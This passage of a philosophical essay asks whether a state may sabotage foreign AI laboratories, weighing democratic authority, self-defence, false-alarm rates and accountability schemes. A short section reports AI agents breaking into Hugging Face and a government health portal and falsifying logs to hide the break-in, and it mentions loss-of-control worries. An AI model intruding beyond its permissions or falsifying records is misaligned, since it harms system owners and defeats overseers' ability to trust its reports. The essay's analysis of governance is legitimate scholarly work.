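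The election also adds little to this argument beyond settling who may command A's armed forces. A dictator could defend his people against a real attack too, and an elected government would have no right to attack a harmless laboratory even if every voter had demanded it. A's right of self-defence does not give an engineer in B a duty to obey A's ministers either. If she honestly and reasonably thinks they are mistaken, she may do nothing wrong by moving the work somewhere else.

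### Are elected governments safer?

Many people would still rather a democracy had the power to stop AI projects than a dictatorship, because a democratic government has to answer for its mistakes. If A bombs the wrong building, journalists can investigate, the opposition can demand an inquiry and voters can dismiss the people responsible, whereas a dictator may face none of this.

It matters, though, that the government answers to its own voters and not to foreigners. Song thinks that solidarity within a state makes representatives more attentive to their constituents than they would be to humanity as a whole. This is good for the constituents, but it should worry people in B and C. Ministers who must choose between a small risk to their own voters and a large risk to the technicians in C have an electoral reason to protect their voters. Secret sabotage makes the problem worse, because voters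 cannot punish a mistake they never hear about.

If elected governments are more reliable, even in their treatment of foreigners, we have a reason to prefer them when somebody must hold this power. But this doesn't yet show that they have authority over people abroad. Similarly, an accountant who would manage a widow's savings much better than she does still needs her permission to take charge of them.

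Raz's theory of authority does connect the two. Roughly, he thought that one person normally has authority over another if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following his instructions than by using her own judgement. On this view, A could have authority over the engineer if it understood the dangers of her system better than she did. It might, since A may have excellent scientists. But winning an election is not evidence that it does, and an unelected government with equally good scientists could have the same authority.

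### Can a demos vote itself power over other people?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people could decide for itself who belonged to it. He held that we might disapprove of a country that denied women the vote, but we shouldn't call it undemocratic. Dahl replied that on this view Britain was arguably already a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song, who describes the exchange, agrees with Dahl that democracy includes values such as equality as well as a procedure for making decisions.

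A's ministers need to avoid Schumpeter's mistake. If a vote among insiders were enough to create authority over outsiders, 5 per cent of British adults could have gained authority over the other 95 per cent by voting among themselves. The ministers can reply that the excluded Britons spent their lives under British law, whereas the engineers in B do not live under A's law. This difference helps to explain why the engineers have a weaker claim to join A's electorate, but not how A came to have authority over them.

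*Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* (Rodin 2025) draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to argue that a state's democratic legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. Rodin thinks Abizadeh makes legitimacy an undesirably open-ended question. If Rodin is right, the engineers can't call A's government democratically illegitimate for leaving them out. But then A's ministers gain nothing by citing their democratic legitimacy to the engineers, since it concerns only A's relationship with its own citizens.

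Nili thinks the debate about who belongs to the demos is a distraction from global reform. We don't need a theory of the demos to know that racist institutions are wrong, and there are strong reasons to admit poor and oppressed migrants that don't depend on one. Similarly, a technician in C has a right not to be killed at work, whoever voted for the strike. This is surely the most important objection to bombing an occupied data centre. But if A wrecks the laboratory's machines without hurting anybody, and the two sides disagree about how dangerous the system was, much of the remaining dispute is about who was entitled to decide.

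Nili also objects that Abizadeh's view would undermine the authority of a state's laws at home. A country with official racial segregation can't claim to embody equality, so it can't demand in the name of equality that people obey laws they believe to be unjust. If controlling a border without foreigners' participation is a similar failure to respect people as equals, every state that does so loses its general claim to authority, even over its own citizens. Citizens might still have good reasons to pay their taxes, but the law's having been made democratically would no longer be one of them.

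A defender of Abizadeh could answer that an equal say creates duties among the people who share it. A's citizens may owe it to one another to obey A's tax law even while A is wronging people in B. Segregation is different because it destroys the equality among citizens on which those duties depend. If this answer works, Nili's objection fails, and a mandate can be fully legitimate at home without helping to justify coercion abroad.

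### Consent from B or C

A could reply that foreigners' own governments represent them. If B's parliament freely signs a treaty that lets A inspect and disable laboratories in B, the laboratories' staff have had the same kind of say over it as citizens usually have over their country's laws. Some of the staff may have voted for parties that opposed the treaty, but people in A are sometimes outvoted too. The staff are in much the same position as Andrić's Lazylanders, who invited a neighbour's police to patrol their roads. Miller also allows that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even if no electorate controls them directly.

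Consent does less in other cases:

| Who consents | What A gains | Whose complaint remains |
|---|---|---|
| B's elected parliament, freely | Permission to act in B, from a body that the staff helped to elect | People in C, if A acts there |
| B's parliament, because A threatens its trade | Very little, since A forced it to agree | B's citizens, including the staff |
| B's dictator | Permission from whoever controls the territory | The staff, who had no part in giving it |
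| C's elected parliament, freely | Permission to act on C's territory | The staff in B, and anyone in C whom the strike would endanger |

C's government can waive its country's complaint about a foreign missile, but it can't waive a technician's right not to be killed by it. It could, however, order the building to close under its own law and make sure everyone had left. Neither parliament represents the laboratory's customers in other countries, or a student there whom A's worldwide ban would forbid to train a system.

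Consent is also hardest to get when A most needs it. If B's parliament agrees that the laboratory is dangerous, B's own police can close it. A's ministers then don't need to cite their election, but they are likely to cite it when B has refused.

A might appeal instead to a more general kind of consent, since the United Nations leaves border control to each state. But this arrangement came from governments, many of them unelected, recognising one another's control. Abizadeh doesn't count it as democratic delegation, because the people under that power had no part in handing it over.

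Even if recognition were enough, it would be awkward for A to rely on it, because the principle that gives A authority over its own border also gives B authority over a laboratory in B.

### Acting for all humanity

A's president may prefer to say that A stopped the laboratory on behalf of all humanity rather than to protect itself, but this claim could increase what A owes to foreigners. Nagel exempted immigration rules from a full justification because states merely enforce them against foreigners and don't make them in foreigners' name. If A claims to act in the name of humanity, it claims to act in the name of an engineer in B too, so it can no longer say that it is merely enforcing its decision against her.

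A state can act for foreigners' benefit without claiming to represent them, just as a woman who pulls a stranger out of a river doesn't claim to represent him. State A would make no such claim if it said only that the laboratory's system threatened people everywhere. But if it said that it spoke for those people, and that they should therefore accept its limit on AI training as their own, it would be treating foreigners much as Nagel thought a state treats its citizens.

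On Nagel's view, if A's own laboratories may train systems above the limit, A would have to justify the inequality to people in B by explaining why they should accept an arrangement that gives A the technology and denies it to them. Being owed this justification doesn't by itself entitle them to a vote. But if A's president cites the election as proof that he speaks for humanity, it is relevant that more than 96 per cent of humanity lives outside A.

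A could escape this duty by saying that it acted only for itself and expects nothing from foreigners except that they stop. Julius complained about this loophole, but using it would make a worldwide limit harder for A to enforce. A would probably need foreign engineers to report secret projects and foreign companies to check what their customers are training. They are more likely to do that for a rule they regard as partly their own than for one that A admits it made for itself.

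## What is owed to foreigners when the danger is urgent?

A's ministers can appeal to self-defence instead of citing their election, and say that nobody has to ask an attacker's permission before fighting back. This is probably the strongest reply to the case for giving foreigners a say, because the ministers can make it while admitting that A coerces people.

The reply works only if the people A coerces are attackers. Most accounts of defensive force set four conditions:

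- Liability: the person whom the defender harms has lost her usual protection against harm, for example by wrongly threatening someone's life.
- Necessity: no milder response would stop the threat.
- Proportionality: the harm the defender causes is not excessive compared with the harm she prevents.
- Imminence: the threat is about to materialise, so she can't wait for help.

### How many of them are attackers?

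A director who knows that the system may kill thousands of people, but keeps training it to beat a competitor, can plausibly be considered an attacker. An engineer who has good reason to think the system is safe is a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether someone can become liable by blamelessly creating a danger, as when a careful driver's brakes fail and his car heads for a pedestrian. The technician in C keeps the machines running for many clients and may not know what any of them is training. The man across the road only lives there, and the customers only paid for a service.

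So the right to fight back without asking covers perhaps a few directors and senior researchers. If A may harm the technician, it must be because the alternative is much worse, and someone harmed for that reason still has a complaint. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a stranger's cabin and burning the owner's furniture. Most people think she was right to do it and that she should pay for the furniture.

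Necessity can require A to approach B's government before sabotaging the laboratory. If B's government would close the laboratory once it saw A's evidence, A has a milder option than sabotage, but A may not learn this unless it asks. Proportionality requires A to count the harm to bystanders, including people who lose banking or hospital services that run on the same machines.

A will find it harder to show that the danger is imminent. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, defines preventive force as military action against harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. They note that an attack usually counts as imminent if missiles are in the air or an enemy has mobilised with apparently aggressive intent. A training run with four months to go is at a much earlier stage than either.

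In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) nevertheless expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state which threatens to sabotage such a project is defending itself. They may be right about a government that wants to dominate the world, but the laboratory in B may only want to sell subscriptions. B's government might seize the system later, but A would be guessing at a decision nobody has yet made.

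There is still a good argument for relaxing the condition. We ask a defender to wait because she may be mistaken and the threat may pass, but waiting makes less sense if she would lose her only chance to stop the harm. Buchanan and Keohane cite the criminal law of conspiracy, under which people can be guilty of planning a robbery that never happens. They also point out that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that by 1939 Germany was harder to stop.

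If A acts months before the harm, though, it also has months to talk to somebody. A may still want to keep quiet, since a warning would let the laboratory move its work. But the need for secrecy is no reason to hurry, and A could still talk to people able to keep the secret.

### Abizadeh on self-defence

Abizadeh makes no exception for force that protects people. Abizadeh's 2008 examples of coercion include officers restraining a man to stop him from committing a murder, so even the would-be murderer can demand a justification. It is easy to give him a good reason, but on Abizadeh's view the law that authorised the officers also needs a democratic justification.

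Abizadeh concedes that coercion can be legitimate before a democratic process exists, but says the state then has a duty to help create one. This seems sensible for emergencies. A might be entitled to stop the laboratory this spring without asking anyone in B. If A stops another one next spring without having proposed a treaty, court or joint body in the meantime, urgency is a much weaker excuse. It is hard for a government to claim it had no time to prepare a procedure if it has been predicting the emergency for years.

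### The laboratory didn't ask anyone either

When the engineers in B complain that nobody consulted them, people in A can reply that, if the system could kill them, the laboratory has been risking their lives without consulting them either.

AI projects have already harmed outsiders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Hendrycks and Khoja are more concerned about "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. They think even a state's allies would have good reason to worry if it tried this, because a loss of control would endanger them too.

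The people who build a dangerous system owe outsiders a justification, though perhaps not for Abizadeh's reasons, which concern coercion. A motorist who speeds past a school endangers the children without coercing them. The all-affected principle still gives people in A a claim against the laboratory, but that claim begins to resemble one about coercion only if the system would put them under someone else's control.

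The retort is a fair answer to the directors, and to B's government if it encouraged them. But the technician in C has not gambled with anyone's life, so A cannot use the retort to excuse ignoring him. The retort also applies to A's own laboratories. If they train equally powerful systems, people in B can ask why nobody consulted them about those.

### How often would A be wrong?

All of this depends on whether the laboratory is dangerous, and a state could easily get this wrong, even with good inspectors. Suppose A inspects 1,000 projects, of which 10 per cent are dangerous. Its inspectors flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects, but also 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

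| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 flagged projects, 180 are harmless, so a flagged project is twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous. A minister who knows that the inspectors catch nine out of ten dangerous projects might wrongly assume that a flagged project is almost certainly dangerous.

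The result depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are. If half the inspected projects were dangerous, fewer than one in five of those flagged would be harmless, but if only one in a hundred were dangerous, about 96 per cent of those flagged would be harmless. A can therefore reduce the share of flagged projects that are harmless by inspecting only projects it already has good reason to suspect.

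A might still be justified in stopping a project with a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, if the danger is great enough. But A should then expect most of the laboratories it stops to have been doing nothing dangerous, and plan for what it will owe them.

On these numbers, A also has a reason to listen to the staff even if it doesn't care about democracy. Suppose A asks each flagged laboratory to explain itself, and its inspectors judge the answers as accurately as before, with mistakes unrelated to their earlier ones. They will still flag 81 of the 90 dangerous projects, but only 36 of the 180 harmless ones. The share of harmless projects among those flagged falls from 67 per cent to 31 per cent, but nine more dangerous projects escape.

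### Can rivals tell what a laboratory is building?

Nobody knows the real error rates, and some critics of the 2025 deterrence proposal doubt that states could judge rival projects reliably. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers may learn to spread training across many sites or hide data centres underground. Even a rival that finds a project may be unable to judge how dangerous the system is. A nuclear attack is usually easy to see coming, but AI may improve in small steps, with no obvious point at which to respond.

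Judging the danger is a bigger problem here than finding the buildings. A satellite can photograph the data centre in C, but the photograph won't show whether the chips inside are training a system to design medicines or weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in September 2025. They say that the most advanced data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, and that most laboratories have such poor security that a capable state could get at their information. They also say that large-scale intelligence recursion would clearly warrant sabotage. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

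They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, not just of their proposal. They hope inspections will eventually supplement spying. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence over an uncontrolled race, but it is little comfort to a harmless laboratory that A mistakes for a dangerous one.

They also write that if a rival hardens its project against attack and refuses demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a harmless company also has reasons to guard its servers and keep its methods from competitors, so inspectors who treated secrecy as proof of danger would flag many harmless projects. Inspectors also can't simply trust a laboratory's records. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, so an honest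 laboratory could unknowingly hand over false records.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about what would provoke sabotage, and compare it to laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". But a judge hears the defendant before deciding what a vague law means, whereas A alone decides what its vague threat meant, and may do so by attacking.

They also say that deterrence works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. That may be true, but A can justify the sabotage to the engineers only if they know A did it. Otherwise, they can't ask A for its reasons or for compensation.

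### Evidence beforehand and penalties afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane designed a scheme to make states answer for preventive force. They were writing soon after the invasion of Iraq and had weapons of mass destruction in mind, not AI. Banta (2020) counts theirs among the most sophisticated attempts to reconcile preventive war with the equal moral worth of all human beings. It works roughly like this:

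1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states, which sets the terms of its accountability.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
3. If the Council authorises the action, the state may go ahead.
4. An impartial body then examines whether what each side said beforehand was accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
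5. If the review goes against the state that acted, it faces penalties. If the review vindicates it, the states that opposed the action face them.

The UN Charter already requires states that use force in self-defence to report to the Security Council, but each state writes its own report and the Charter sets no penalty for an unfavourable one. Under the scheme, an outside body would write the report. A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it deposit assets before it acts, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. The state might also veto the findings. The Council could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to treat votes on the report as procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

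If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own requirements for evidence and review. This fallback would matter a great deal for AI, since the United States and China can each veto any Council action against them. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because he thought it safer for the Council to do nothing when great powers are in sharp conflict. On that view, a coalition that bypassed a Chinese veto to authorise an attack on a Chinese data centre would remove a safeguard in the kind of conflict it was meant for.

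The scheme also has a problem with AI, because if A destroys the laboratory's half-trained system, reviewers may have nothing left to examine and would have to guess what the system would have become. After invading Iraq, by contrast, the United States could look for the weapons it had claimed were there. A could reduce the problem by copying the system first, if that is safe, or by publishing the evidence it relied on so that reviewers can judge whether its decision was reasonable.

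Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, disputes the proposal's claim that preventive force can sometimes be justified. Good procedures may not be enough to justify it. The prospect of a penalty gives A a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the technician in C liable to attack, and a review that finds A was wrong to kill him will not help him.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper about humanitarian crises and coups, Buchanan and Keohane become sceptical of their own fallback, a coalition of democracies. Democratic leaders answer to their own citizens and not to foreigners, so the coalition may give too little weight to the harm it does abroad. Review procedures might help with that, but China and Russia would still see the coalition as a hostile alliance. Buchanan and Keohane also criticise other scholars' proposal for a "concert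 of democracies", whose members would promise not to use force against each other. The members could authorise intervention elsewhere while being exempt themselves, much like a country that shuts down foreign AI laboratories but not its own.

The later paper favours agreements made in advance. An elected government would choose a group of states and authorise them to intervene on its own territory if certain things happened, such as a violent coup. The government could withdraw this permission at any time. The agreement would still require evidence before an intervention and a review after it.

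A and B could apply the same idea to AI through a treaty in which B's parliament freely lets A disable laboratories in B. But if B could withdraw at will, it might do so just when its laboratory was about to succeed, and A would again lack B's consent to act.

### Does a government have to hear foreigners?

The 2004 scheme mainly makes states answer to other states. State A would have to convince the Council, but the scheme doesn't guarantee a hearing to the engineers, or to the technician if his own government doesn't care about him.

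The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti gives foreigners a more direct claim. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he argues that a government is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens, so it must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy. He compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and thinks this idea no longer fits a crowded world in which countries depend on one another. In 2011, he wrote that the duty applies to policies with effects abroad even if no treaty requires it.

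Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) says that the argument it sets out "invites the foreigner to have voice". On this view, participation is valuable in itself and also leads to better-informed decisions. The false-alarm calculation supports the second point, since the engineers may know something about their system that A's inspectors don't.

Benvenisti's duty covers more people than Abizadeh's, because it doesn't depend on coercion. Even if A only sabotaged the machines, it would have to consider the blind customer who relies on the laboratory's system to read her post. But the duty demands less, since A could listen to her and still decide against her. On the range from bare reasons to a vote, Benvenisti asks for something close to a hearing.

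A can't use the idea of trusteeship to justify intervening. States have often claimed to act for humanity as a cover for colonial rule, and Benvenisti argues that a government should open its own decisions to foreigners, not that it may take over theirs. By the same argument, if the laboratory endangers people in A, B's government has a duty to take that danger into account before it lets the work continue.

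International law has moved a little in this direction. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, including by rejecting the idea that a state's responsibilities are purely domestic. But the court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, which is a different issue from whether a state must hear a foreign engineer before sabotaging her work.

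### What A can do without giving a warning

A can't hold a public hearing on whether to sabotage the laboratory on a particular date, but many legal systems combine secrecy with public rules. A published law may allow the police to search a house without notice. Anyone can read and criticise that law, though only the police know which house they will search next. A could likewise publish the level of danger at which it will act, the evidence it requires and the means it will use, while keeping the date secret.

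Kant thought that a policy towards other people is unjust if it would fail once they knew about it. Deterrence does well by this standard, because a threat works only if people know about it. Secretly corrupting other people's research does worse, because engineers who knew that A did this would check their data for tampering, though the policy might still work often enough to be worth adopting openly.

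A could also appoint someone to argue for the foreigners in secret. Britain and Canada already use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some cases where the government uses secret evidence to remove a foreigner. Such a lawyer could question A's inspectors before the ministers decided. She would be a poor substitute for the engineers, because she couldn't ask them what a suspicious piece of code was for, but she would probably catch some mistakes.

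| What A does | Does it give foreigners reasons? | Does it give them a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a rule in advance and explains it | Yes, for the rule but not for its use in a particular case | Only if they help to write it |
| Lets a special advocate argue for them in secret | No, only their advocate hears the reasons | A limited hearing, through someone they didn't choose |
| Publishes its evidence afterwards | Yes, but late | No, unless it lets them influence later decisions |
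| Accepts an outside review with penalties | Yes, if the findings are public | A hearing afterwards, if the reviewers take their evidence |
| Pays compensation | Not by itself | No |
| Never admits what it did | No | No |

Compensation is the easiest of these duties to confuse with the others. If A pays for the laboratory machines it destroyed, their owners may be no worse off but still not know why A did it. Payment also can't help the dead, and it is hard to put a price on the eight months an engineer spent looking for a fault A had planted.

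A rule that A announces in advance helps people in B most, because they can avoid the sabotage by staying below the limit. It is also the only one of these measures that could easily give them a real say. A needs to keep particular operations secret, but it can discuss the general rule openly for years before having to apply it. So the urgency of a particular case is a poor reason to exclude foreigners from writing the rule.

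### The American and Chinese AI dialogue

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, though not rules for sabotage. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China confirmed both plans the day after the summit.

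The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

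US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet around a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

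Such a channel could still prevent some mistakes. If American officials saw something alarming in a Chinese data centre, they could ask about it before acting, and the answer might work like the second round of questions in the false-alarm calculation. But reports of the agreement describe warnings about incidents, not a duty to give notice before disabling the other side's project. The channel would also give a hearing only to the two governments. If A and B had one like it, B's officials could explain what the laboratory was doing, but C's government would not be included, even though the missile would land on its territory.
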